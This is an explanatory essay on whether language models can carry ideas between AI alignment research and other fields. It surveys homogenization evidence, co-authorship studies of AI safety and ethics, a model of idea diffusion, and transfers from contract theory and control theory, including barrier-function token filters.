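# Language models as bridges between AI alignment communities and outside fields

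## The claim that language models connect separate research communities

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Its researchers belong to several communities that publish in different places, use different vocabularies and rarely read one another's work. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many of them have also used large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text that answer questions in ordinary language and, in current versions, search the web. Researchers ask these models for literature reviews, criticism of drafts and new ideas. Some people who study science expect researchers who consult the same few models to start thinking alike, while others expect the models to expose researchers to ideas from distant communities that they would not otherwise have encountered.

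This worry is usually called homogenization, a narrowing of the range of ideas a group pursues. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) argues that as more people in a field rely on one model, their choices of analysis become more alike. In an interview with Scientific American, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett described two ways this could happen. In a "monoculture of knowing", research drifts toward the questions that AI tools handle well, because those tools raise output. In a "monoculture of the knower", the tools replace human thinkers and a single standpoint replaces many, so false assumptions survive that a more mixed group would have caught. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which concerns research that people hand largely to AI agents, attributes part of the problem to training data dominated by English-language, Western, mainstream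 academic work. Agents therefore favour well-known methods and highly cited papers, and a researcher who leaves the literature review to an agent may never encounter an unorthodox method.

The evidence that language models make people's work more alike is mixed so far. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer of 19 studies with 61 effect sizes. It found a small but statistically significant homogenizing effect, which was stronger in tasks that constrained the possible answers than in open-ended ones. Similar wording is easy to mistake for similar ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) separated the two by studying programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Entries to the same contest grew more alike in their surface syntax but not in their approach to the problem.

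In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that research was narrowing by measuring the average overlap in words and technical terms between pairs of papers, using 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025. Physics and mathematics stayed flat. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow after 2022, but much of that came from standard boilerplate about licensing and contributor roles. Computer science narrowed almost in a straight line, though the trend began long before 2022 and slowed slightly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to the field's convergence on deep learning and generative AI. A study of 41.3 million papers by the sociologist James Evans and colleagues, summarized in the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, is less reassuring. It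 found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, while AI adoption shrinks the volume of topics studied across science by 4.63%. That figure concerns AI tools in general, so it is weak evidence about chat assistants.

### The optimistic reply

The strongest form of the reply is that a model trained on many literatures can answer an alignment question with a result from a field the asker has never read, and can explain that result in the asker's vocabulary. A human colleague can do this for at most a few fields.

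In *Roadmap for using large language models (LLMs) to accelerate cross-disciplinary research*, Ke and Ribeiro (2025), theoretical biologists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describe three capabilities that could help language models connect fields: their training text includes research from many disciplines, current models can search for more, and they can turn specialist jargon into plain language. If all three work, an outsider no longer needs to know beforehand that a result exists, or to learn a field's jargon in order to read it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) end *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* with the same hope. They write that if language models help outsiders understand the deep knowledge that disciplines communicate in jargon, "siloed disciplines may more productively engage with one another". They offer this as a subject for future research,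 not as a finding.

The economist Robin Hanson makes the most ambitious version of this claim in *The promise of polymath LLMs*, and directs part of it at the alignment community. He argues that online thinkers about AI risk have relied too much on abstractions of their own making and would do better with vetted ones from biology, culture or economics. Someone who knows $N$ fields can look for useful work at $N(N-1)/2$ intersections, so twenty fields give 190 pairs, far more than one career can cover. Hanson thinks most of these intersections are neglected, partly because the organizers of an event on two fields invite the most prestigious people from each rather than the less prestigious people who specialize in the overlap. He proposes that models go through pairs of distant areas, look for contradictions between them, work out a consistent view and repeat. He concedes that models may not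 yet reason well enough to do this.

The reply doesn't fully answer the worry about homogenization, because the reply is mostly about individuals and the worry is about groups. Suppose a thousand alignment researchers ask the same model the same question and all receive the same theorem from control theory. Each has now read more widely, but the group has gained only one idea, and if everyone drops their current work to pursue it, the range of work shrinks. Links between fields therefore counter homogenization only if different people get different ideas from them.

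### The communities, and why alignment may need the bridge

Four communities matter most here, and each has its own typical questions about AI systems.

- Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and optimization are, and people pursue it largely outside universities. A definition in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, speaks of "philosophical clarity and mathematical formalizations of building blocks". A typical question: under what conditions would a system that pursues a goal let someone change that goal?
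- Academic machine learning is the university and conference community that builds learning systems and tests them empirically. A typical question: how much does a system's performance fall when the data it meets differ from the data it learned from?
- Control theory is the engineering mathematics of keeping a changing system within chosen limits. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) asks a typical question: if an AI component inside a feedback loop may retune the controller, call new tools and revise the task while the loop is running, does the loop stay stable and safe?
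- Economics studies how people and organizations choose and how they respond to incentives. A typical question: how should one reward an AI system whose work one can observe only in part?

Even the names of fields can mislead. AI safety researchers use "AI control" to mean the oversight of models they do not trust, which is a different subject from control theory. A newcomer who asks an assistant about "control" may get an answer about either one.

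These communities already exchange some ideas. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers, as a control loop in which the model is the system, the human feedback is the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller. Yet it calls the intersection of the two fields fragmented. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues more sharply that alignment research underuses formal control theory and as a result often produces observations about particular models instead of the general guarantees an engineer would want.

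Many alignment researchers call their field preparadigmatic, a notion that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, meaning that it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. In a mature field, missing an idea usually just delays progress, because everyone is working on recognized problems and someone eventually reaches the solution by another route. In a preparadigmatic field, the missed idea may be a better statement of the problem itself, and a whole group can spend years on a formulation that researchers in a neighbouring discipline have already tried and abandoned. Researchers in such a field therefore need outside ideas more than those in a mature field do. But most outside ideas will not fit the constraints of the problem, and the bad ones are harder to reject when researchers have not agreed on those constraints.

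### Four steps: exposure, comprehension, transfer, uptake

An idea has to go through four steps to move from the field where it began (the source field) to one that might use it (the target field). Exposure means a researcher encounters the idea. Comprehension means she understands it well enough to apply it. Transfer means someone restates it for the new problem and its assumptions still hold. Uptake means it appears in finished work that others in the target field build on.

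The study of stability offers an example of exposure. Suppose an alignment researcher worries that a model which keeps learning from its users after release will drift away from the behaviour its developers intended. She asks an assistant whether anyone has studied this kind of drift, and it mentions Lyapunov's method from control theory, which she has never heard of.

To understand the method, she has to work out what it shows. The system has a state $x$ that changes by a rule $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$, and the desired state $x^*$ is one where the system stays if left alone. If some function $V$ is zero at $x^*$, positive everywhere else, and never rises from one step to the next, so that $V(f(x)) \le V(x)$, then, given continuity, a system that starts close enough to $x^*$ stays close to it. $V$ acts like energy, or the height of a marble in a bowl. She also has to notice that "stability" means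 different things in the two fields. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) points out that control engineers tie the term to dynamic systems, while AI researchers also apply it to static ones and mostly mean that a shift in the dataset does little harm. If she misses this difference, she may conclude that her existing robustness tests already show what the method would.

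Transfer is harder. The state now has to be something in a neural network. Perrier gives a toy version in which the state is the vector of the model's parameters $w_t$, and one training step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the correction that the optimizer applies and $\xi_t$ is random noise from training on small batches of data. A safety score is then a weighted sum of the parameters, plus more noise. With this restatement one of the method's assumptions fails. Noise can knock the parameters away even from the ideal setting, so $V$ will sometimes rise and the simple guarantee lapses. The researcher can fall back on a weaker condition, that $V$ falls on average whenever the parameters are far from the target, and she then gets a weaker conclusion, that they keep returning to its neighbourhood. She still has to ask whether a real model's safety is anything like a weighted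 sum of its parameters. Perrier calls this part "the simplest linear-Gaussian surrogate".

It would count as uptake if she proved a usable condition for a real system and other alignment researchers relied on it in their own papers, but not if someone only praised the analogy in a blog post.

An idea can fail at any of these steps, and help with one does not carry over to the next. Plain-language translation helps with exposure, but a plain summary can leave out the conditions on which transfer depends. *A compositional philosophy of science for agent foundations* calls for something stricter, a "dictionary" between fields that preserves what each one knows. According to Hanson, each field has an expert version for its members and a public version for outsiders, and people in the target field tend to reject the expert version when it differs from the public one they have in mind. So a researcher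 could lose her audience by getting the idea exactly right. Each case in the following sections is judged by which of the four steps it shows.

### Three versions of the claim

"Language models connect research communities" can mean three things: that models can make such links when asked, that researchers encounter ideas from more distant fields in their ordinary use of the tools, or that the resulting research is better. Each claim needs different evidence, and enthusiasts often conflate them.

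The claim about ability is the easiest to support. Ke and Ribeiro found that ChatGPT and similar models, "when specifically asked" to connect fields, sometimes produced ideas that seemed new to them and apparently unexplored in the literature. Harvard Physics' *Find promising research leads* gives a procedure for making such connections. The user describes a question and the places already searched, and an AI agent looks through neighbouring fields for work with a shared structure or method. The agent can also follow citation chains to find clusters of related papers that do not cite each other, which usually means that two communities are working on the same problem without knowing it.

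In ordinary use, however, an assistant usually answers the question it is asked. If the researcher in the example had asked whether her model was "robust to distribution shift", a phrase from machine learning, she would probably have received a good summary of the machine-learning literature on robustness. The summary would have been correct and helpful, but it would have come from the field she already reads. Ke and Ribeiro say that the quality of a response depends heavily on the prompt, and they advise users to state their expertise and needs. This advice is sensible, but those details may also steer the model toward the literature of the user's own field. The journalist Benj Edwards, quoted in Willison (2024), hoped early on that language models would break down the walls between fields, but he added that they are strongest at translating information that the user provides.

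*There's more low-hanging fruit in interdisciplinary work thanks to LLMs*, written by someone who was developing a theory of human connective tissue with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommends asking a model whether "field XYZ" has any useful insights into one's problem. To ask this, a researcher must already suspect that the field is relevant. Only records of what people read and cite can show whether such questions are common enough to matter. Some people predict that language models will expose researchers to a wider range of work, while others predict more attention to famous papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found more varied reading, though that reading could still be within one field.

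The claim that language models lead to better research needs the most evidence. Ke and Ribeiro warn that a model's list of cross-field ideas may contain many that are infeasible or illogical, although the explanations often sound reasonable on the surface, so someone with expertise has to sort them. It isn't enough to show that people who use assistants produce better work, because help with code or prose could have the same effect. One would have to trace the improvement to the borrowed idea, which testimony seldom does. When a reader asked the connective-tissue theorist for an example of Gemini's useful output, the theorist preferred to wait for publication, which was two or three months away and, by the theorist's own guess, would have taken two years without the model. The theorist's most concrete example was ordering a 1986 philosophy book after asking Gemini about prior work, which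 counts as exposure on the four steps.

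## How separate the communities are and why ideas stay in their own field

The case for language models as bridges assumes that researchers would otherwise rarely meet ideas from outside their own community. People who have tried to measure how separate alignment is from other fields have mostly studied the border between AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety includes alignment as well as topics such as misuse and robustness. AI ethics, a fifth community, deals with harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Researchers on both sides want AI systems to respect human values, and many publish at the same conferences, so this border ought to be easier to cross than the one between alignment and control theory.

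### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine are general conferences on machine learning, AI and language processing, and three specialize in ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which left 11,831. The keyword search let in many irrelevant papers (in a hand-labelled sample, the false positive rate was 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics), so they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the papers that were mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

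They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of terms it matched. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. They classed 2,874 papers as pure safety (a score of 1), 2,959 as pure ethics (a score of 0) and only 609 as mixed (anything in between). They scored each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

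Roytburg and Miller's list of safety terms is broad and includes "explainability", "testing" and "black-box models". *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reserves "AI safety" for work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and puts work on the robustness and explanation of ordinary deployed models in a separate category. By this narrower definition, 2,182 of 69,290 papers at ten conferences are about safety, though the share grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The safety researchers in Roytburg and Miller's data are therefore a larger and more mixed group than alignment researchers.

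To map collaboration, Roytburg and Miller linked any two authors who had written a paper together, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of links stay inside one field. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both if every link is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics. For each link between the fields, there are then about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, and $(2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1)$ is 83.1%. This calculation has no separate category for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left out their links or assigned them to one field. Since mixed authors are the most likely to carry ideas between fields, "over 80% of collaborations" probably overstates the separation.

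Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the two fields by tracing the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of these chains, and the top 1% on 58.0%. (The abstract, including in the version published in July 2026, gives the first figure for 5% of papers, but the results count authors.) When they deleted the 100 best-connected authors, the share of links inside one field rose from 83.1% to 85.8%, and after 400 deletions it reached 90.7%. They conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a few individuals.

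Their own control comparison weakens this conclusion. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random over the same network, 86.4% of the chains still passed through the top 5% of authors. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people co-authoring with many others and has little to do with the border between the fields. Within five links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs can do so, which means that ethics researchers are about as far from one another as they are from safety researchers. The data are better evidence that researchers prefer co-authors from their own field than that a handful of brokers connect the two fields.

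Inside AI safety, researchers look more connected. *What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post by social science PhD students, maps co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. Within it, university and company researchers form separate clusters, linked by people who have worked in more than one place. These people make up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers than any university, but they rank well below the elite universities in their ties to other well-connected institutions.

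The students chose the 200 papers by hand to capture what practitioners regard as the canon, and checked the selection against four reading lists, including LessWrong's own. This method favours work the community already recognizes and tends to miss people at its edges. One commenter pointed out that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, and guessed that including similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Universities may also look more central than they are, since fellows in such programmes often list the university where they are studying. With about nine distinct authors per paper, relatively few shared names are enough to connect nearly everyone in one network.

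Researchers can follow each other's work for years without writing a paper together, and ideas also spread through textbooks, talks and blog posts. Roytburg and Miller accept this and describe their co-authorship result as a measure of social and institutional separation. They considered using citations but decided against it, partly because a citation may express agreement, criticism or mere courtesy.

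### Shared problems, few references

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closer to measuring what researchers read because they analyzed the full text of papers. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset and from 35 labs and individual researchers. They used an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, to check whether each paper refers to the other field. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers do not.

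The model also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously it engages with the other field's positions) and integration (how far it combines the concerns of both fields). 95.4% of papers scored low on both, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call disengagement, and only 59 papers scored high on both. These scores are rough. When the two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the higher figures aren't an independent check.

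AI ethics and AI safety remain disengaged even though they work on common problems. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, how to learn what people value and what happens when new data differ from the training data. Researchers in both fields also object to tests that measure the wrong thing. Ethics researchers have complained that many benchmarks never define what they claim to measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains "not". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a joint account of what evaluations can establish as the largest opportunity for the two fields to work together.

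About 34% of safety papers mention AI ethics but still count as disengaged, which is awkward for the premise that researchers need help finding outside ideas. The researchers who wrote these papers already knew the other field existed and cited it in passing, so an assistant that pointed them to the same literature would have told them little new. The ideas that do pass between the fields are mostly arguments about values and governance, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes alignment will also import techniques. None of the 59 papers that scored high on both counts deals with robustness to adversarial attack, a topic that about 20% of the disengaged papers address.

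The communities are separate partly because of how alignment research developed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts that the field began around a nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and that most academics long dismissed it as a fringe interest. Alignment researchers built their own funding, training programmes and places to publish, including LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum. This lets them respond to a new model within days, whereas even a fast conference takes about three months, but it also means that outsiders seldom check their work. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, keep reinventing methods that NLP already has. Lack of access is unlikely to be the reason, since most machine-learning papers are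 free online.

David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in machine-learning venues. In 2023 he listed their answers: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Transformer relies on interviews and examples like these, so it can't show how common the pattern is. It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the field's largest funders.

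None of these studies measures how separate agent foundations is from control theory or economics. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the papers they studied may not reflect discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of agent foundations appears. A proper measurement would compare what authors on those forums cite and discuss with the journals of the other fields. It is plausible that alignment researchers seldom read control theory or economics, but the evidence so far is testimony and inference from studies of more closely related fields.

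### Why new ideas spread less widely than they did

A researcher can also find an outside idea and fail to understand it well enough to use it. In *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, Berkes and Gaetani (2026) argue that this obstacle has grown. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for medical terms that first appeared in an abstract between 1980 and 2009, such as "leptin" and "chemokine". For each term, they compared the abstracts of papers that used it in its first year with those of papers that used it within ten years.

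The breadth of a concept was measured with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Breadth is the median distance between the embeddings of a concept's early papers and those of its later ones. Across 42,470 concepts, breadth fell by about 0.06, or roughly half a standard deviation, between concepts introduced in 1980 and those introduced in 2009.

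The distance could also have shrunk because biomedical papers in general grew more alike. To test this, Berkes and Gaetani replaced the papers that adopted each concept with random papers from the same year and subject. The distance for these random papers rose slightly over the period. Biomedical papers in general therefore did not converge, and the decline reflects which papers adopted the new concepts.

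Their explanation is a model in which people adopt an idea only if they understand it. Fields sit on a line from $i = 0$, the field where the idea began, to $i = 1$, the most distant field. The idea has a depth $k$, meaning how far it lies from basic principles and so how much prior knowledge it builds on. Its author chooses how accessible to make the language, $a$, where a higher value means plainer wording. Comprehension in field $i$ is then

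$$\Gamma(i) = \zeta - \lambda k^{\psi} a^{-\phi}\, i - \eta k a .$$

The constant $\zeta$ is how well people understand a self-evident idea. The middle term is the comprehension lost to distance. It grows with depth and shrinks with plainer wording, which Berkes and Gaetani call the bridging effect. The last term is the comprehension lost because plain wording is less precise. This loss, which they call dilution, affects every reader, including those in the author's own field.

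Each potential adopter needs some minimum level of understanding, $q$, which depends on what she wants to do with the idea. She adopts it if comprehension, $\Gamma(i)$, is at least $q$. Berkes and Gaetani assume $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across readers, so the share of a field that adopts the idea equals $\Gamma(i)$. If comprehension is 0.6, 60% of that field adopts the idea.

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms work against each other. Let $\zeta = 1$, $\lambda = 0.2$, $\eta = 0.05$, $\phi = 1$ and $\psi = 0.5$. The example compares a shallow idea ($k = 1$) with a deep one ($k = 4$), each in technical wording ($a = 1$) and in plain wording ($a = 2$).

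| Share of readers who adopt | Home field ($i = 0$) | Halfway ($i = 0.5$) | Most distant ($i = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow idea, technical wording | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| Shallow idea, plain wording | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Deep idea, technical wording | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Deep idea, plain wording | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Plain wording lowers comprehension of the shallow idea by five points in its home field and raises it by five in the most distant field. For the deep idea, plain wording lowers comprehension by twenty points in the home field and doesn't raise it in any field. In the most distant field, it adds twenty points by bridging the distance but loses twenty because it is less precise.

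This happens because $\psi$ is below 1, which makes the cost of imprecision grow faster with depth than the benefit of bridging. An author who wants as many adopters as possible will then write more technically as ideas get deeper. Berkes and Gaetani add that authors care more about readers close to them, and they weight adoption in field $i$ by $e^{-\delta i}$. The author's best choice is

$$a^*(k) = \left(\frac{\phi\lambda\,\Omega(\delta)}{\eta}\, k^{\psi - 1}\right)^{\frac{1}{\phi + 1}},$$

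where $\Omega(\delta)$ equals one half when the author values all readers equally and falls as the preference for her own field grows. With the numbers above and no such preference, she chooses $a = 1.41$ for the shallow idea and $a = 1$ for the deep one. With $\delta = 2$, an adopter in the most distant field counts for about 14% of one at home, and her choices drop to 1.17 and 0.83. Researchers who tell Krueger that everyone they want to talk to already works with them have a high $\delta$.

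The biomedical data fit the model, though some of the links are weak. The share of common words in abstracts that introduce a concept fell by about four percentage points between 1980 and 2009. Concepts introduced in plainer language spread more broadly. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of common words is associated with an increase in breadth of 19% of a standard deviation, and this association shrinks by about a third when Berkes and Gaetani compare only concepts from the same subject and year. Depth is harder to observe, so they use the specialization of a concept's first authors as a proxy. An increase of one standard deviation in specialization is associated with a decrease in breadth of only about 5% of a standard deviation.

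Plainer concepts might spread further because they are more general. To account for this, Berkes and Gaetani also compared adoption of the same concept across fields that were more or less familiar with its vocabulary. When familiarity was one standard deviation higher, the chance that at least one paper in the field adopted the concept was over five percentage points higher. Differences between concepts can't explain this result, but a field may share a concept's vocabulary because it already works on a related problem. The controls for subject, field and year probably account for only part of this. Adoption here also means only that a paper's abstract contains the term, which is a weaker standard than uptake, the last of the four steps. The data cover only the health and life sciences, so applying the result to control theory or economics is an extrapolation.

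### What a language model would change in the model

Berkes and Gaetani mention language models in one sentence of their discussion, suggesting that such tools may make it easier to translate complex ideas into forms that non-experts can use. Their model lets us be more specific about how. In it, the author writes one text for everybody and so has to pick a single value of $a$. With an assistant, each reader can pick her own value. She also depends less on the author's goodwill, so the author's preference for nearby readers matters less.

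In the numerical example, restating the deep idea for each reader helps only a little, because it just chooses a better point on the same tradeoff between bridging and dilution. Suppose the author has chosen $a = 1$. The best wording for a reader in the most distant field is $a = 1.41$, which raises adoption in her field from 40% to 43%. For a reader halfway along the line, the author's wording was already the best.

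The gain is much larger if the assistant changes the tradeoff between plainness and precision. A plain summary loses precision partly because its length is fixed, but a reader in conversation can ask about whatever it left out. If these questions halved the penalty for imprecision, from $\eta = 0.05$ to $0.025$, the best wording for the most distant reader would be $a = 2$, and adoption at that distance would rise to 60%. So on this account the benefit of a language model depends mostly on how much of the content survives in its plain versions, and less on how plain it can make them.

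As an illustration, Berkes and Gaetani took the abstract of a 1996 paper on immune defence in fruit flies, which later contributed to a Nobel Prize, and had ChatGPT rewrite it in more accessible language without changing its substance. The share of common words rose from 77.9% to 92.7%. The embedding distance between the two versions was 0.196, while a different paper on the same narrow topic was 0.334 away from the original. The rewrite clearly kept the subject, but a biologist would need to check whether it kept the claims, because two texts can have nearly the same embedding even when one omits a condition that the result needs.

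The model treats everyone in every field as a potential adopter who has already come across the idea, so it can't show what a search tool adds by finding it. It also assumes that people who adopt an idea have understood it. But a reader with a fluent summary from an assistant may think she has passed her threshold when she has not.

Lyapunov's method, from the earlier example, shows how this could happen. An assistant might tell the alignment researcher that if the energy-like quantity never rises, the system settles back to its target after a disturbance. This explanation is clear and memorable but wrong. A marble in a frictionless bowl, for example, never gains energy and stays near the bottom, but it rolls back and forth forever. To conclude that the system returns, she needs the stronger condition that the quantity keeps falling whenever the system is away from the target. A control engineer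 would notice the missing condition, but the alignment researcher probably would not, and she might then expect a model's drift to correct itself.

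## Three ideas people carried into alignment from other fields

In a forum discussion about what kinds of researcher alignment needs, one commenter thought that the field's best big-picture insights come largely from other disciplines, such as economics, game theory, evolutionary biology and physics. The commenter named no particular insight, so this is only one person's impression. But some ideas did come from other fields, and three of them, from economics, control theory and statistics, show what the people who brought them into alignment had to do. A language model doing this job would have to do the same work or leave it to its user.

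### Economics: contracts that leave things out

The comparison between AI systems and hired workers owes much to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Gillian Hadfield, who then worked in law and economics at the University of Southern California. The paper starts from the principal–agent problem, in which one person (the principal) hires another (the agent) whose interests differ from their own. The ideal solution is a complete contingent contract, which fixes what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. A reward function has the same form, since it sets how much each of a learning system's actions is worth in each situation.

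In practice, people can rarely write such a contract. They can't foresee every circumstance, and drafting terms for the ones they do foresee takes time and money. Some terms are useless because no court could verify whether anyone had kept them. Parties also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for a fixed price doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched these reasons with reasons why designers specify rewards badly:

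| Why a contract has a gap | Why a reward function has one |
|---|---|
| The parties did not think of the case | The designer did not think of it, and the system causes side effects |
| Drafting the term costs too much | Engineering the reward costs too much |
| No court could verify the term | No known method lets a system learn it |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward later |

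"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Researchers should therefore look for the best incomplete reward, just as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield took their main lesson from legal scholarship. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase anyway, because the contract also has implied terms. If she breaks it, she may lose her job, feel ashamed or have to pay for it. Courts and social norms determine these terms, and both parties can roughly predict them, so they can safely sign an incomplete contract. A robot rewarded for each box has no implied terms, so it will knock the vase over. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment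 will need norms from outside the reward function. They don't mean a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on context. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, the vase may not matter, unless the patients consider it sacred.

Parts of the theory did not carry over. A worker has her own interests before anyone hires her, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the two still conflict whenever the written reward differs from what the designer wanted. Bargaining is harder to translate. Many contracts have gaps because one party withheld information during negotiations, but nobody negotiates a reward function with a machine. External penalties don't transfer easily either, since a robot can't pay damages or lose its reputation in the way a worker can. As a substitute, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose something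 like guilt, where the system loses reward whenever it predicts that people would judge an action wrongful. This requires a reliable predictor of such judgments, which they leave to future research.

Economists have shown that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them by test scores, because a bonus for scores draws effort away from goals that are harder to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may likewise need a weaker reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers can have an effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that aggressive driving scores 10 for speed and 2 for cooperation, and considerate driving scores 7 and 4. If both count fully, aggressive driving scores higher, by 12 to 11. If speed counts half, considerate driving scores higher, by 7.5 to 7. But if the reward includes only speed, aggressive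 driving still scores higher after the reward is halved. It is easy to miss that the economists' advice works for teachers because they have other reasons to teach well, which a designer has to put into the car's reward.

*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) restates the parallel at length, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites it. These papers show that the framing spread, which is weaker than uptake in the sense used here. Stronger evidence of uptake would be a training method that others rely on and whose design depends on a result from contract theory.

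### Control theory: a safety filter for text

Control engineers can keep a car from hitting obstacles with a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the car's state $x$ that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A filter between the driver and the car changes the driver's command as little as possible while making sure that

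$$h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) \ge -a\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < a \le 1.$$

This is the same as $h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-a)\,h(x_k)$, so if $h$ is not negative now, it won't be negative at the next step. The number $a$ limits how quickly the car may approach the obstacle. If the car is 10 metres away and $a = 0.3$, it must be at least 7 metres away after one step, 4.9 after two and 3.43 after three. With $a = 1$, the filter only requires that the car not hit the obstacle.

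Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) applied this condition to a language model in *CBF-LLM*, which they presented partly as a bridge between control engineering and language processing. In their version, the state is the text so far, and each step adds one token, a word or piece of a word. The function $h$ is a classifier that scores the text. For each candidate token, the filter computes what $h$ would be if the model added it, and removes the candidates that break the condition.

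Suppose the current text scores 0.8 and $a = 0.3$, so the next score must be at least 0.56. The model offers three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which would bring the score to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The filter removes the first and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. With $a = 0.8$, the minimum is only 0.16 and all three tokens stay. (One formula in the 2024 paper has the inequality the wrong way round, though the algorithm has it right. Anyone who copied the formula would keep the tokens that the filter should remove.)

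Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on Meta's Llama 3, with positive text as the goal and an existing sentiment classifier as $h$. The model wrote 100 continuations of a sentence that tells someone they will be a good researcher and stops at "but". The filter rejected an average of 162 tokens per continuation with $a = 0.3$ and 138 with $a = 0.8$. A plain blocklist, equivalent to $a = 1$, rejected 210. They took this as a sign that the barrier condition reaches the goal with less interference than a blocklist.

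A later experiment casts doubt on that advantage. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) used the openings of 50 Reddit posts and had another language model score the results from 0 to 1.

| Filter | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 |
| $a = 1$ (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 |
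| $a = 0.8$ | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 |
| $a = 0.6$ | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 |
| $a = 0.4$ | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 |
| $a = 0.2$ | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| $a = 0$ | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 |

Every filter made the text more positive, but varying $a$ between 1 and 0.2 made little difference, and some settings rejected more tokens than the blocklist did. Positiveness rose sharply only at $a = 0$, where no token may lower the score, and one sample there ended in a string of cheerful hashtags. In this test, the part from control theory added little to the blocklist.

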